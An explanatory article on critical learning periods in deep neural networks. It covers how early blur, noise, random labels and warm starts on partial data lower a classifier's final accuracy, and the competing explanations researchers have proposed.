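# Critical learning periods in deep neural networks

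## What is a critical learning period in a neural network?

A critical learning period is a phase of a neural network's training, usually near the start, in which a temporary flaw in the data or the training procedure lowers the network's final performance, even though training continues long after the flaw is gone. The term comes from neuroscience, where one example is kittens that lose the use of an eye because it stayed shut in early life. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) applied the idea to artificial networks.

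The researchers trained an image classifier, a network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. For the first part of training, they shrank every picture to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which blurred it and destroyed the fine detail. Then they switched to the sharp originals and trained for another 160 passes through the collection. A control network got only the 160 sharp passes. If the blur had lasted long enough, the network that began with it ended less accurate than the control, in the worst cases with about three times as many errors.

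Starting with blurred pictures harmed the network, even though the pictures had correct labels, a blurred ship still looks something like a ship, and the network had more training in total than the control. Researchers call a deliberate, temporary flaw like this a deficit. Clean training is the training after the deficit is removed.

### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the outputs of the layer below and passes the result upwards. The number of layers is the network's depth. In an image classifier, the lowest layer receives the pixels of an image $x$, and the top layer outputs a probability $p_w(y|x)$ for each class $y$, where $w$ denotes all the weights.

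Training usually begins from random initialization, which means that every weight starts at a random value and the network's first answers are guesses. The loss is a number that measures how bad the answers are. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, the average over the $N$ training examples of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label:

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_w(y_i|x_i)$$

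It is zero when the network puts all its probability on the right labels, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples (128 pictures in the blur experiments), works out how the loss on that batch would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight in the direction that reduces it:

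$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of those responses, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so an epoch on it takes 391 steps.

Most practitioners start with a high learning rate and let it decay, so that the weights change quickly at first and settle later. Achille and his co-authors began at 0.05 and multiplied the rate by 0.97 after every epoch, which halves it about every 23 epochs and brings it below a twentieth of its starting value by epoch 100. A network whose deficit ends late therefore has to recover in small steps, and much of the dispute over critical periods concerns this effect.

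Accuracy is the share of examples that the network classifies correctly. Training accuracy is measured on the examples used for training, and test accuracy is measured on examples held out from training. A large network can reach 100% training accuracy partly by fitting quirks specific to the training pictures, so test accuracy is the figure that matters. In this literature, "final performance" nearly always means test accuracy at the end of the run.

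Regularization is any change to training meant to improve performance on unseen data. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) studied two common forms in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*. Weight decay adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ is a constant and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. This pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Data augmentation adds randomly altered copies of the pictures, such as shifted crops and mirror images, to the training set under the same labels.

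Pre-training is training on other data or another task before the one of interest. Fine-tuning is the later training on the task of interest, starting from the pre-trained weights instead of random ones. Training a network on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones follows this pattern. Pre-training generally helps, which is partly why a case where it does harm attracted attention.

### What the effect is not

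The most obvious alternative to a critical period, when a network scores low after an early deficit, is that the network is merely behind and would catch up with more training. Experimenters therefore continue training on clean data until accuracy levels off. This clean training lasted 160 epochs in the blur experiments and 180 in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022), where the deficit affected only one of a network's two inputs. A plateau does not fully rule out slow learning, because under a decaying learning rate accuracy levels off partly because the steps have become tiny, whether or not the network has reached its best possible result.

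Underfitting is a different failure, in which a network cannot match even its training data, perhaps because it has too few weights or its regularization is too strong. The damaged network and its control have the same architecture, so a shortage of weights cannot explain a gap between them, and training loss shows whether the damaged network is underfitted for some other reason. When Golatkar and colleagues switched regularization off at various points in training, the training loss fell to essentially zero every time. Some of those networks still had lower test accuracy, so they had fitted their training data in a way that generalized less well to new images.

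In a critical period, earlier training limits what a network can learn later. This is the reverse of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new makes a network abruptly lose an old skill. The evidence for a critical period is a bad score on the most recent data, whereas the evidence for forgetting is a bad score on the old task. A network first trained on blurred pictures could forget everything about them and still classify sharp ones worse than it should. It lacks plasticity, the ability to change and reach good performance when the data or the task change.

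### Two experimental designs

Nearly all the evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In the first, which we can call the removal design, the deficit lasts from the start of training until epoch $t_0$, followed by a fixed amount of training without it. Experimenters repeat the run for many values of $t_0$ and plot final test accuracy against $t_0$. A flat curve means the network recovers however late the deficit is removed, while a falling curve shows how long the deficit can last before recovery is incomplete. This design cannot identify which epochs did the damage, because a deficit that ends later also lasts longer.

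The basic control is the run with $t_0 = 0$, which has as much clean training as the others but less training overall. With a deficit of 100 epochs, the damaged network trains for 260 epochs and the control for 160, and this difference in length might itself raise or lower accuracy. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with an added control that trained on clean pictures for the same total number of epochs as the damaged network, and the drop in accuracy remained.

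Neither control accounts for the learning rate. If the rate decays from the first epoch, a network with a 100-epoch deficit starts training on sharp images at a twentieth of the original rate, whereas both clean controls trained on sharp images while the rate was still high. Separating the effect of the deficit from that of the schedule requires holding the rate constant or restarting the schedule when the deficit ends. Achille and colleagues tried a constant rate of 0.001 and still found a critical period, on a longer time scale.

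The sliding-window design fixes the length of the deficit and moves its onset. Achille and colleagues used a window of 40 epochs. If $E_k(t)$ is the final test error after a deficit that lasts from epoch $t$ to epoch $t+k$, and $E_0$ is the final error with no deficit at all, then the sensitivity at $t$ is

$$S_k(t) = E_k(t) - E_0$$

Because every deficit has the same length, the curve of $S_k$ against $t$ shows the effect of timing alone, and its peak marks the epochs when a deficit does the most harm. The same method works for helpful interventions. Golatkar and colleagues applied regularization only during a 50-epoch window and measured the gain over a network trained without it.

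The baseline here is a run of equal length without the deficit. When the total length is fixed, a late deficit leaves the network less time to recover, so it may look more harmful than it is. In one experiment by Kleinman and colleagues, on recognizing actions from pairs of video frames, every run lasted 120 epochs and the deficit window lasted 20. A deficit that began at epoch 10 was followed by 90 clean epochs, while one that began at epoch 90 was followed by only 10. Golatkar and his co-authors addressed this problem by training for 50 more epochs after the latest windows. The bias cannot have produced the usual finding that late deficits do little harm, because it makes late deficits look worse.

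Learning-rate decay is more troublesome because it has the opposite effect. Steps are small late in training, so a late deficit can hardly change the weights, and the network may look robust when it is only changing slowly. The remedy is again a constant rate. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) kept the rate at 0.01 in a much simplified kind of network and blocked one of two parallel chains of layers for 150 epochs. Blocking it at the start of training changed which chain learned what, while blocking it from epoch 750 had a negligible effect. The schedule is therefore not the whole explanation, at least in that simple case, although the experiment measured how learning was divided between the chains, not the network's accuracy.

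### Three claims under one name

People who write about critical periods may be asserting any of three things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

- **Timing:** a deficit of a given length does more harm early in training than late.
- **Persistence:** the harm is still there after a stated amount of clean training under a stated procedure.
- **Irreversibility:** no later training of any kind would remove the harm.

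As the network experiments use the term, a network has a critical learning period if the damage from a deficit depends on when the deficit occurs and persists after it is removed. Either property can occur without the other. Early deficits might reduce accuracy more than late ones, but their effects might disappear completely after another 500 epochs. Or a 40-epoch deficit might permanently reduce accuracy by two points whenever it occurred, so the damage would last but no period would be critical. The sliding window is the better test of timing, and the removal design is the better test of persistence.

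No finite set of experiments can establish that the effects of an early deficit are irreversible. A failure to recover is evidence only about the training schedules researchers tried, and one success is enough to refute the general claim. Achille and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the effects "cannot be overcome, no matter how much additional training is performed". In their removal experiments, they trained the network for 160 more epochs, which is good evidence that the effects persist but little evidence about what other interventions would do. When Pawlak raised the learning rate back to its initial value at the end of the blur, most of the gap disappeared.

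Neuroscientists make this distinction by separating sensitive periods from critical ones. Knudsen (2004), in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, defines a sensitive period as a limited time in which experience affects the brain unusually strongly, and a critical period as a sensitive period whose effects are irreversible. He gives the example of the barn owl, which locates prey by sound. Young owls with altered hearing or vision develop an abnormal internal map of where sounds come from, more readily than adults would. They can still acquire a normal map after the juvenile period if their senses are restored to normal and their environment is rich enough, so the period is sensitive but not critical. Dehorter and Del Pino (2020), in *Shifting Developmental Trajectories During Critical Periods of Brain Formation*, report that biologists lack a consensus on the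 terms, though they too propose irreversibility as the dividing line. By that standard, the blurred classifier has a sensitive period. Machine-learning researchers still use the word "critical", and it is safest to read it in their papers as meaning that timing matters and the effects persist, but not necessarily that they are irreversible.

Some later papers also use the term in claims that neither design tests. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models and forgotten languages, concerns a lasting trace of early experience, which need not lower performance. *IDSISA* (2026), a proposal for making models unlearn chosen training data, describes an early critical period in which a network's eventual features are "largely determined", and uses this to justify reading those features off a model after three epochs. It notes in its appendix that three epochs may be too few where the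 period is longer. Three would clearly have been too few in the original blur experiments, where sensitivity peaked at around epoch 30, because a network's eventual features are not yet fixed while a deficit can still change how it develops.

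## Which early deficits leave lasting damage?

Blur is the early deficit with the best-documented lasting harm. Achille and colleagues mainly used a convolutional network, in which each layer slides small filters across the image and outputs how strongly each patch matches each filter. The lowest filters cover 3 by 3 pixels and can respond to edges and fine texture, while higher layers combine those responses over larger areas. Blur preserves the object's colours and rough outline, but leaves little except smooth shading in each 3 by 3 patch.

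Networks that switched to sharp pictures early enough ended with accuracy close to the control's. Final accuracy fell steeply if the blur lasted beyond roughly epochs 40 to 60. An earlier version of the paper, *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017), reports a test error of about 6.4% with no blur and over 18% after 140 epochs of blur. The damage persisted even though each network in that version then had 300 epochs of clean training, compared with 160 in the later version. However, the learning rate had decayed to about a seventieth of its starting value by epoch 140.

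In the sliding-window experiment, a 40-epoch blur did the most damage when it covered roughly epochs 30 to 70. At epoch 30, a network trained on sharp pictures is still improving quickly. Once its accuracy has levelled off, the same blur has little or no effect. The network is also less sensitive in the very first epochs than around epoch 30, which fits the removal experiments, where a blur that ended by epoch 40 did little damage.

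### Noise, upside-down pictures and swapped labels

Achille and colleagues repeated the removal experiment with three other deficits. Turning every picture upside down had almost no lasting effect. Networks that trained on inverted pictures for more than 100 epochs quickly reached normal accuracy on upright ones. Inversion keeps all the fine detail, and a filter that detects horizontal edges works just as well on an inverted ship.

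The researchers also swapped the class labels according to a fixed rule, so that, say, every ship carried the label "frog" and every frog the label "truck". Final accuracy hardly changed, and the structure of a classifier makes this unsurprising. Write $\phi(x)$ for the values that reach the top layer when the network receives image $x$, and $w_k$ for the top-layer weights of class $k$. The network gives each class a score $s_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x)$ and picks the highest. If $\pi$ is the swapping rule, a network trained on swapped labels gives an image of class $y$ its highest score under $\pi(y)$. New top-layer weights

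$$w'_k = w_{\pi(k)}$$

put every score back in its proper place. The layers that compute $\phi$ can stay exactly as they are.

For the most drastic deficit, the researchers replaced each picture with a fixed pattern of random noise but kept its label. Nothing in the noise indicated the class, so the network could only memorize which pattern went with which label. They used noise instead of blank images because a network that always receives the same blank input quickly learns to give a trivial answer and then cannot train on new data. Early noise lowered final accuracy, but clearly less than early blur did. This is surprising at first, since blurred pictures contain a good deal of information about the classes and noise contains none.

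Achille and colleagues explain the difference by what the network learns during the deficit. It wrongly learns from blurred pictures that images have no fine structure, but it learns almost nothing about natural images from noise, so there is less to undo. The filters in the lowest layer support their account of blur. A network trained only on sharp pictures develops many filters with rapidly alternating patterns, which pick out fine detail, while one trained only on blurred pictures develops smooth filters. A network switched to sharp pictures after the critical period failed to develop the fine-detail filters. Measurements of Fisher information also support the explanation, since blur concentrated the network's effective connectivity in the top layer, whereas noise shifted it towards the lower layers.

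Some researchers think early blur may be helpful. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) cites a hypothesis that infants' poor eyesight helps the brain build robust representations of whole objects.

Achille and colleagues also conclude, more broadly, that deficits in high-level features have no critical period. Their evidence is weak because it comes from only two deficits, inversion and label swapping. Both affect only high-level features, but they also leave all the information in the data intact, and either fact could explain the quick recovery. A deficit that ruined overall shape but spared fine detail, such as shuffling large patches of each picture, would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't test one.

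### Rival explanations for the blur result

Vanishing gradients are one ordinary feature of training that could produce the blur result without any special early phase. Training computes gradients from the top layer down, and in a deep network they can shrink along the way until the lowest layers barely change. A lowest layer that had adapted to blur would then keep its smooth filters. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, has shortcut connections that carry gradients past intermediate layers and make this much less likely, yet its critical period was sharper than the original network's. Achille and colleagues also measured the gradients directly and found that prolonged blur did not shrink those that reached the first layers. If anything, it seemed to enlarge them.

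The researchers also found a critical period for blur in a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The effect therefore does not require convolutional filters or photographs. The network had five hidden layers, from 2,500 units down to 500. It was trained with a constant learning rate and no weight decay, so the effect does not require learning-rate decay or weight decay either.

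Varying weight decay in the original setting changed the shape of the critical period. Without weight decay, the period was shorter and sharper. Stronger weight decay made it longer and milder, until the network no longer trained properly. The researchers suggest that weight decay slows training and keeps the upper layers from adapting to the deficit on their own, so the lower layers must also learn new features. The curve was similar when plain gradient descent was replaced with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients, so a quirk of one optimizer is unlikely to be the cause.

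The critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate of 0.001, so the falling learning rate is not the whole explanation. But the original schedule took about 128 epochs to fall to that rate, and a network held there takes only small steps throughout training. The experiment therefore does not show whether small steps prevent recovery, though Pawlak's success with learning-rate resets suggests that they are a large part of the reason.

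Networks with more convolutional layers lost more accuracy to the same blur, and the 2017 version states that shallow networks showed no critical period. This counts against the idea that a bad start harms all models equally, and it fits the researchers' view that the damage comes from how processing is divided among layers. However, each block added in this experiment also doubled the number of filters per layer and halved the resolution of the image passed to later layers, so depth may not explain the whole effect.

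### Random labels

We can infer very little about wrong labels in general from the harmlessness of swapped labels, because swapped labels still follow a rule. If each picture instead gets a random label, two nearly identical ships may be labeled as a frog and a cat, and the network can reach full training accuracy only by memorizing individual pictures. Reordering the top layer then can't restore the right answers.

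In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) used random labels to put a network in a bad starting state. They made several copies of each training picture, blanked out a random share of the pixels in each copy, and gave each copy a random label. After a network had memorized the copies, they trained it on the original pictures with the true labels. They also trained a control network on the true labels, starting from random weights. They ran the experiment on four architectures and four image datasets, five times each.

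With plain gradient descent, the pre-trained networks fitted the true labels as well as the controls did, usually with 100% training accuracy, but did much worse on new pictures. The loss of test accuracy reached 40% in the worst cases. Adding regularization or momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, removed most or all of the loss. These are the average test accuracies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

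| Training on true labels | From random weights | After random labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Plain gradient descent seems to have converged to the nearest set of weights that fitted the true labels. Relative to the size of the final weights, the weights moved 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 from the random-label start. With all three additions, the distances were 3.9 and 12.4 respectively. Some of that increase may be an artefact, because weight decay shrinks the final weights, which inflates the relative distances. Still, judging by their accuracies, the networks almost certainly escaped the effect of the random-label start.

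Random errors in the labels during later training can also help a network recover. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) describes a network prepared in the same way, with zero training loss and 48% test accuracy. After further training with random label noise, the network came within 1% of the ordinary baseline.

Liu and colleagues always put the random labels first, so their experiment tests whether the damage lasts, but not whether its timing matters. It also shows how much persistence can depend on the training method. Achille and colleagues trained with weight decay and with shifted and mirrored pictures, and their networks still did not recover from a long blur. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, much the same measures left only half a point of damage from random labels. Blur may therefore be harder to undo than pure memorization, but the learning rates also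 differed. Liu and colleagues kept theirs at 0.1 for the first 150 epochs, whereas the blurred networks had to recover at a small and shrinking rate.

That experiment used the same pictures with random labels and then with true ones, so the network may have done worse because it had memorized wrong labels for those pictures. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues avoided this problem in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) by using different pictures in each phase. They trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels and then on 25,000 others. Between the phases they replaced the top layer and scaled the remaining weights back to their original overall size. They used no weight decay or augmentation.

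Pre-training on random labels sped up or slowed down later training on real labels, depending on the set-up. Later training was faster after 120 epochs with five random classes and slower after 80 epochs with 50 random classes. The two set-ups also differed slightly in learning rate and in the scale of the initial weights. In both, the network ended with lower test accuracy on real labels than one trained from scratch. The researchers note this but do not investigate it. Over more than 3,000 training runs on CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet collection, random-label pre-training often sped up later training and rarely slowed it, but it raised test accuracy slightly in only a few cases.

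Maennel and colleagues trace the speed-up to the lower layers. Small patches of a photograph vary much more in some patterns of light and dark than in others, and the lowest filters pick up those patterns even when the labels are random. The researchers prove this for an idealized case in which the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero and the initial weights have the same distribution in every direction. Let $\Sigma_x$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction, and $\Sigma_w$ that of the first-layer weights after training on random labels. Every eigenvector of $\Sigma_x$ is then also an eigenvector of $\Sigma_w$, so the weights vary along the same principal directions as the data. In a simple network, drawing new random filters with the learned covariance, instead of transferring the trained filters, gave almost the whole speed-up.

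Maennel and colleagues attribute the slow-down to the upper layers. The units in these networks output zero whenever their input is negative, and a unit that outputs zero for every picture receives no gradient and cannot change. In the slower case, many upper-layer units reached this state as soon as the second phase began, which left less of the network available for the new task. Widening one layer of a smaller network from 64 units to 1,024 reduced the harm. They suggest that this kind of early specialization may explain critical periods in general.

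Whether a deficit appears harmful can also depend on how the network is tested. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) compares early states of a network by deleting most of the weights, returning the rest to their early values and retraining them. In this test, pre-training on random labels for ten epochs gave no benefit, and pre-training on them for longer did harm. But 40 epochs of blurred pictures with correct labels prepared the network about as well as 500 steps of normal training. This does not contradict Achille and colleagues, since 40 epochs is at the lower edge of the harmful range, normal training began afresh after the blur, and the test measured the accuracy of the pruned network rather than the full one.

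### Early features that are good enough to keep

In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) propose an explanation for why a network would recover better from noise than from blur, and it does not depend on blur itself. They were interested in agents that learn by trial and error, whose training data change as their behaviour improves, but tested the idea on CIFAR-10.

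In their first experiment, all the labels started out wrong, and the researchers corrected a fixed number after every epoch until all were right at epoch 1,000. In one version, each wrong label stayed the same until it was corrected. In another, they drew new wrong labels every epoch. Training then continued for 1,500 epochs with correct labels and a constant learning rate, a more demanding test of persistence than 160 epochs at a decaying rate. Final training accuracy was almost normal, but test accuracy levelled off well below that of a network trained on correct labels throughout. This happened even though the networks trained with momentum and weight decay, which together had removed the harm in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

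Igl and colleagues suspected that partly correct labels caused the damage. On their account, a network tends to reuse features it has already learned if they are somewhat useful for the new task, even when better ones exist. Lasting damage should therefore come from partly useful features, because the network replaces useless ones and doesn't need to replace ideal ones.

They tested this by training networks for 700 epochs with a fixed share of the data intact, then for 800 epochs on the full, correct data. After the first phase, they froze everything below the top layer, trained a new top layer on the correct data, and used its test accuracy to measure how useful the early features were. Early features that supported only about 30% accuracy barely reduced the network's final performance, while those that supported about 60% reduced it markedly. The networks that recovered poorly also spread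 their information over more separate features, as one would expect if each old feature was less general than a new one would have been.

These results are evidence against silent units as the main cause, at least in these networks. If early training did its damage mainly by shutting units down, the networks with the least useful early features should not have recovered so well. The results could also explain the order Achille and colleagues found. Features learned from inverted pictures or swapped labels are close to ideal, features learned from noise are nearly useless, and features learned from blurred pictures are useful but second-rate. This explanation is an inference, because Igl and colleagues did not test blur, and it does not explain why noise does any lasting harm. It does cover all four deficits without a separate rule for high-level features.

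### A wider range of corruptions

Pawlak's 2025 replication used ResNet-18 with the original settings and imitated the blur with strong pixelation. Accuracies were about one percentage point lower than in the original, but the curve had the same shape. This outside confirmation is useful because Achille and Soatto also co-wrote several of the later papers on critical periods.

Pawlak then tried 17 corruptions from CIFAR-C, a standard set of degraded versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures, each at level five, the highest in the set. With a decaying learning rate, they fell into three groups by the accuracy the network lost:

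- **Mild, no measurable loss:** changes of brightness or colour saturation, and spatter.
- **Medium, under two points:** Gaussian, defocus, motion and zoom blur, fog, frost, snow, and impulse noise (scattered pixels set to extreme values).
- **Strong, over two points:** pixelation, elastic warping, compression artefacts, Gaussian and speckle noise, and glass blur, which displaces pixels locally.

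With a constant learning rate, some mild corruptions gave slightly better results than clean training, perhaps because they acted as data augmentation. The boundaries between the groups are not very reliable, because the ranking partly depends on how the makers of CIFAR-C scaled each corruption. A given level of fog may not remove as much information as the same level of pixelation.

Pawlak explains the pattern by spatial frequency, meaning how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel. On this account, corruptions that remove medium and high frequencies should do more harm than those that add high-frequency noise, because they leave the network only coarse features to learn. Tests of three corruptions at extrapolated levels partly support this. All three did more damage as they became more severe, and at level nine Gaussian noise did less damage than pixelation or Gaussian blur. But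 at level five, Gaussian noise did the most damage of all after 140 epochs and Gaussian blur was only in the medium group, so frequency alone cannot explain the ranking. The ranking better fits Pawlak's looser summary that corruptions disturbing spatial structure do more harm than those changing only colour or intensity.

Noise that partly covers a picture also differs from the noise in the original experiments, which replaced the picture entirely. Pawlak expects that if the added noise were strong enough to hide the object completely, the harm would shrink again towards the level that Achille and colleagues found. Igl and colleagues' account implies the same, since the features would go from poor to useless.

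### Deficits in only some classes

These experiments all applied the deficit to the whole training set. Pawlak also corrupted the pictures of only one, two or five of the ten classes during the early phase, and compared the network's final mistakes with those of a network trained without the deficit. With one corrupted class, the network later assigned many pictures of other classes to it. With five, it often misclassified pictures from the corrupted classes as belonging to the clean ones, and vice versa. Confusion among the classes that were never corrupted did not increase.

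A likely reason is that the corruption itself identified the class, though Pawlak did not test this directly. If only ships are pixelated, a network can recognize them by the pixelation without learning much about what ships look like. When the pixelation disappears, the network has to learn to separate ships from other classes late in training. The order of the classes in CIFAR-10 may have made the five-class result worse. Cats, deer and automobiles are in the first half, and dogs, horses and trucks are in the second, so several of the pairs that are hardest to tell apart had one corrupted class and one clean one.

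This kind of damage is easy to miss because overall accuracy can remain high while the errors are concentrated in a few classes. Pawlak also reports that changing the learning rate repairs this damage less well than damage from a deficit in the whole training set.

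## Does starting on part of the data cause the same harm?

A network can also end up less accurate if it trains on only some of the pictures at first and the rest arrive later, even when, unlike in the cases described so far, every early picture is sharp and correctly labelled. Starting a round of training from weights already trained on earlier or partial data is called a warm start. If warm starts worked well, they would reduce the computation companies need. A social media site, for example, receives new posts every day, but nearly all of today's data was already there yesterday, so training from random weights each morning would repeat most of the work.

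For many simpler models, a warm start does work. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are two equally large sets of examples drawn at random from the same source. The loss on all the data is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}L_A(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}L_B(w)$$

Both terms estimate the same underlying average, so weights that minimize $L_A$ should nearly minimize $L$. If the loss is also convex, meaning its surface is a single bowl, gradient descent with suitable step sizes reaches the same lowest loss from any starting point, so starting near the minimum only shortens training. Logistic regression, a classifier with one layer of weights, has a convex loss.

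Many different settings of a deep network's weights fit the training data perfectly, and some of them do much worse than others on new pictures, as in the random-label experiments. The starting point can therefore affect which setting the network ends up with.

### Half the data, then all of it

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, split a set of training pictures at random into two halves. They trained a network on one half until it converged, and then on both halves together. A control network started from random weights and trained on everything. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). These are some of the accuracies on held-out pictures:

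| Model and optimizer | Data | From random weights | Warm start |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18, gradient descent | CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | SVHN | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, gradient descent | CIFAR-10 | 40.5% | 39.6% |
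| Logistic regression, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The difference between the last two columns is the warm-start gap. For logistic regression, it was below one point on every dataset, as the convex argument implies. For the deeper networks, it was usually several points, although ResNet-18 with Adam had almost no gap on SVHN. The warm-started ResNet reached the same training accuracy as the control, so the gap did not come from a failure to fit the training data.

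The warm-started network still benefited from the second half of the data. A ResNet-18 trained with Adam on CIFAR-10 scored 70.5% after the first half alone, and adding the second half raised its score by 3.9 points rather than the 7.5 that were possible.

These accuracies are very low for ResNet-18, which can exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. Ash and Adams held out a third of the images, used no data augmentation and kept the learning rate at 0.001, the lowest value in the usual schedule for this network. This setup keeps the comparison simple, but it doesn't show whether the gap would remain under normal training.

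Starting on part of the data causes the same harm in at least some cases. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) trained ResNet-18 first on 70 of the CIFAR-100 classes and then on all 100, using shifted and mirrored pictures and a decaying learning rate. The network that simply continued from its old weights learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than one that started from random weights. This test is harsher than splitting the data into two random halves, because the new pictures also belonged to new classes.

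The evidence on weight decay is mixed. When Ash and Adams applied the same penalty to warm-started networks and networks trained from scratch, the warm-started ones were less accurate at every strength tried. At the strongest penalty, accuracy was 63.9% with a warm start and 72.7% from scratch, though results varied by several points between runs. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), which also starts from half the data, similar penalties made most small warm-started networks more accurate than those trained from scratch, but gave no advantage in the larger VGG-16.

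### How little partial training it takes

Ash and Adams hoped to avoid the harm by adding the second half of the data sooner. They saved the network every five epochs during the first phase and started full training from each saved copy. Even a few epochs on half the data lowered the final accuracy. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, found the same after five to ten epochs with Adam. The network had not yet reached 100% accuracy on the first half, so the damage can begin before a network has completely memorized its early data.

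This grace period looks much shorter than the roughly 40 epochs of blur that Achille and colleagues' networks tolerated. The comparison is rough because those networks started with a much higher learning rate and used data augmentation.

Real data often arrive in small instalments. Ash and Adams simulated this by adding 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to ResNet-18's training data each round and training it to convergence every time. Continuing from the previous round's weights was far quicker than starting again, but it gave lower accuracy, and the gap grew as the data accumulated. They saw the same pattern when they trained a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, to classify film reviews. Berariu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as they divided the data into more stages, and that it fell further when each stage introduced mostly new classes. Making the networks wider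 or deeper did not remove the gap.

Berariu and colleagues also tried a smooth transition, gradually raising the chance of drawing each picture from the full set instead of the initial subset, but a few epochs of biased sampling still left a gap. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), however, reports that plasticity loss becomes less of a problem when tasks change gradually. These findings do not necessarily conflict, since one task slowly turning into another differs from a single task whose data slowly become more varied.

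### Gradient imbalance and its rivals

Ash and Adams suggest that the trouble comes from how unevenly old and new examples push on the weights. For an example whose correct class is $y$, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss $\ell$ with respect to the score $s_k$ of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, and $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ equals one for the correct class and zero for the others. If the network already gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the derivative for that class is only −0.001. If it gives 0.2, the derivative is −0.8. All the gradients in the lower layers are built from these values.

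A warm-started network has already fitted the old half of the data, so $\nabla L_A$ is close to zero and the first steps depend almost entirely on $\nabla L_B$. When training starts from random weights, the two gradients are about the same size. Ash and Adams measured much larger gradients from new pictures than from old ones in warm-started networks. They compare this to training one network on several tasks at once, where such imbalances are known to cause difficulty. Their remedy, shrink-and-perturb, scales down all the weights and adds a little noise. It evened out the gradients and closed the generalization gap.

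That success is suggestive, but the remedy changes much more than the balance of the gradients. The imbalance can also be brief. Verwimp and colleagues found smaller gradients for old examples at the start of the second phase, but no noticeable difference between old and new classes after about 100 steps. Ash and Adams had used an especially small learning rate to make the effect easier to see. A short imbalance might still matter if the first steps determine which solution the network reaches, but nobody has shown that they do.

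Berariu and colleagues propose a different mechanism, based on noise. Each training step uses a small batch of examples, so its direction is partly random. Early in training, this randomness can move the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss and into a wide one, where solutions often generalize better. A pre-trained network already ignores irrelevant details such as background patterns, so its gradients vary less from batch to batch and it is more likely to stay in a narrow valley. In support of this, a tenfold higher learning rate in the second phase, which amplifies the remaining noise, removed much of the gap. However, larger steps would also help if the weights simply had further to move.

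Igl and colleagues' explanation that networks reuse second-rate features applies here too, since features fitted to a few pictures are often good enough to reuse on many. The cause is still an open question. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on restoring plasticity, lists smaller gradients, weak changes in features and the compounding effects of small early datasets as separate explanations from different research groups.

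### What a small dataset has in common with blur

Ash and Adams compared their result with the blur experiments and concluded that the phenomenon is more general, since it occurs even when the early and late pictures come from the same distribution. Pawlak studied both cases with the same design. Instead of blurring the early pictures, he restricted the network to 1,000 clean ones (2% of CIFAR-10), then trained it for the usual 160 epochs on the full set. The longer the restriction lasted, the lower the final accuracy. Smaller subsets did more harm than larger ones, and the 2% subset reduced accuracy substantially more than any of his image corruptions. Pawlak concludes that a warm start is a kind of deficit whose severity depends on the size of the subset.

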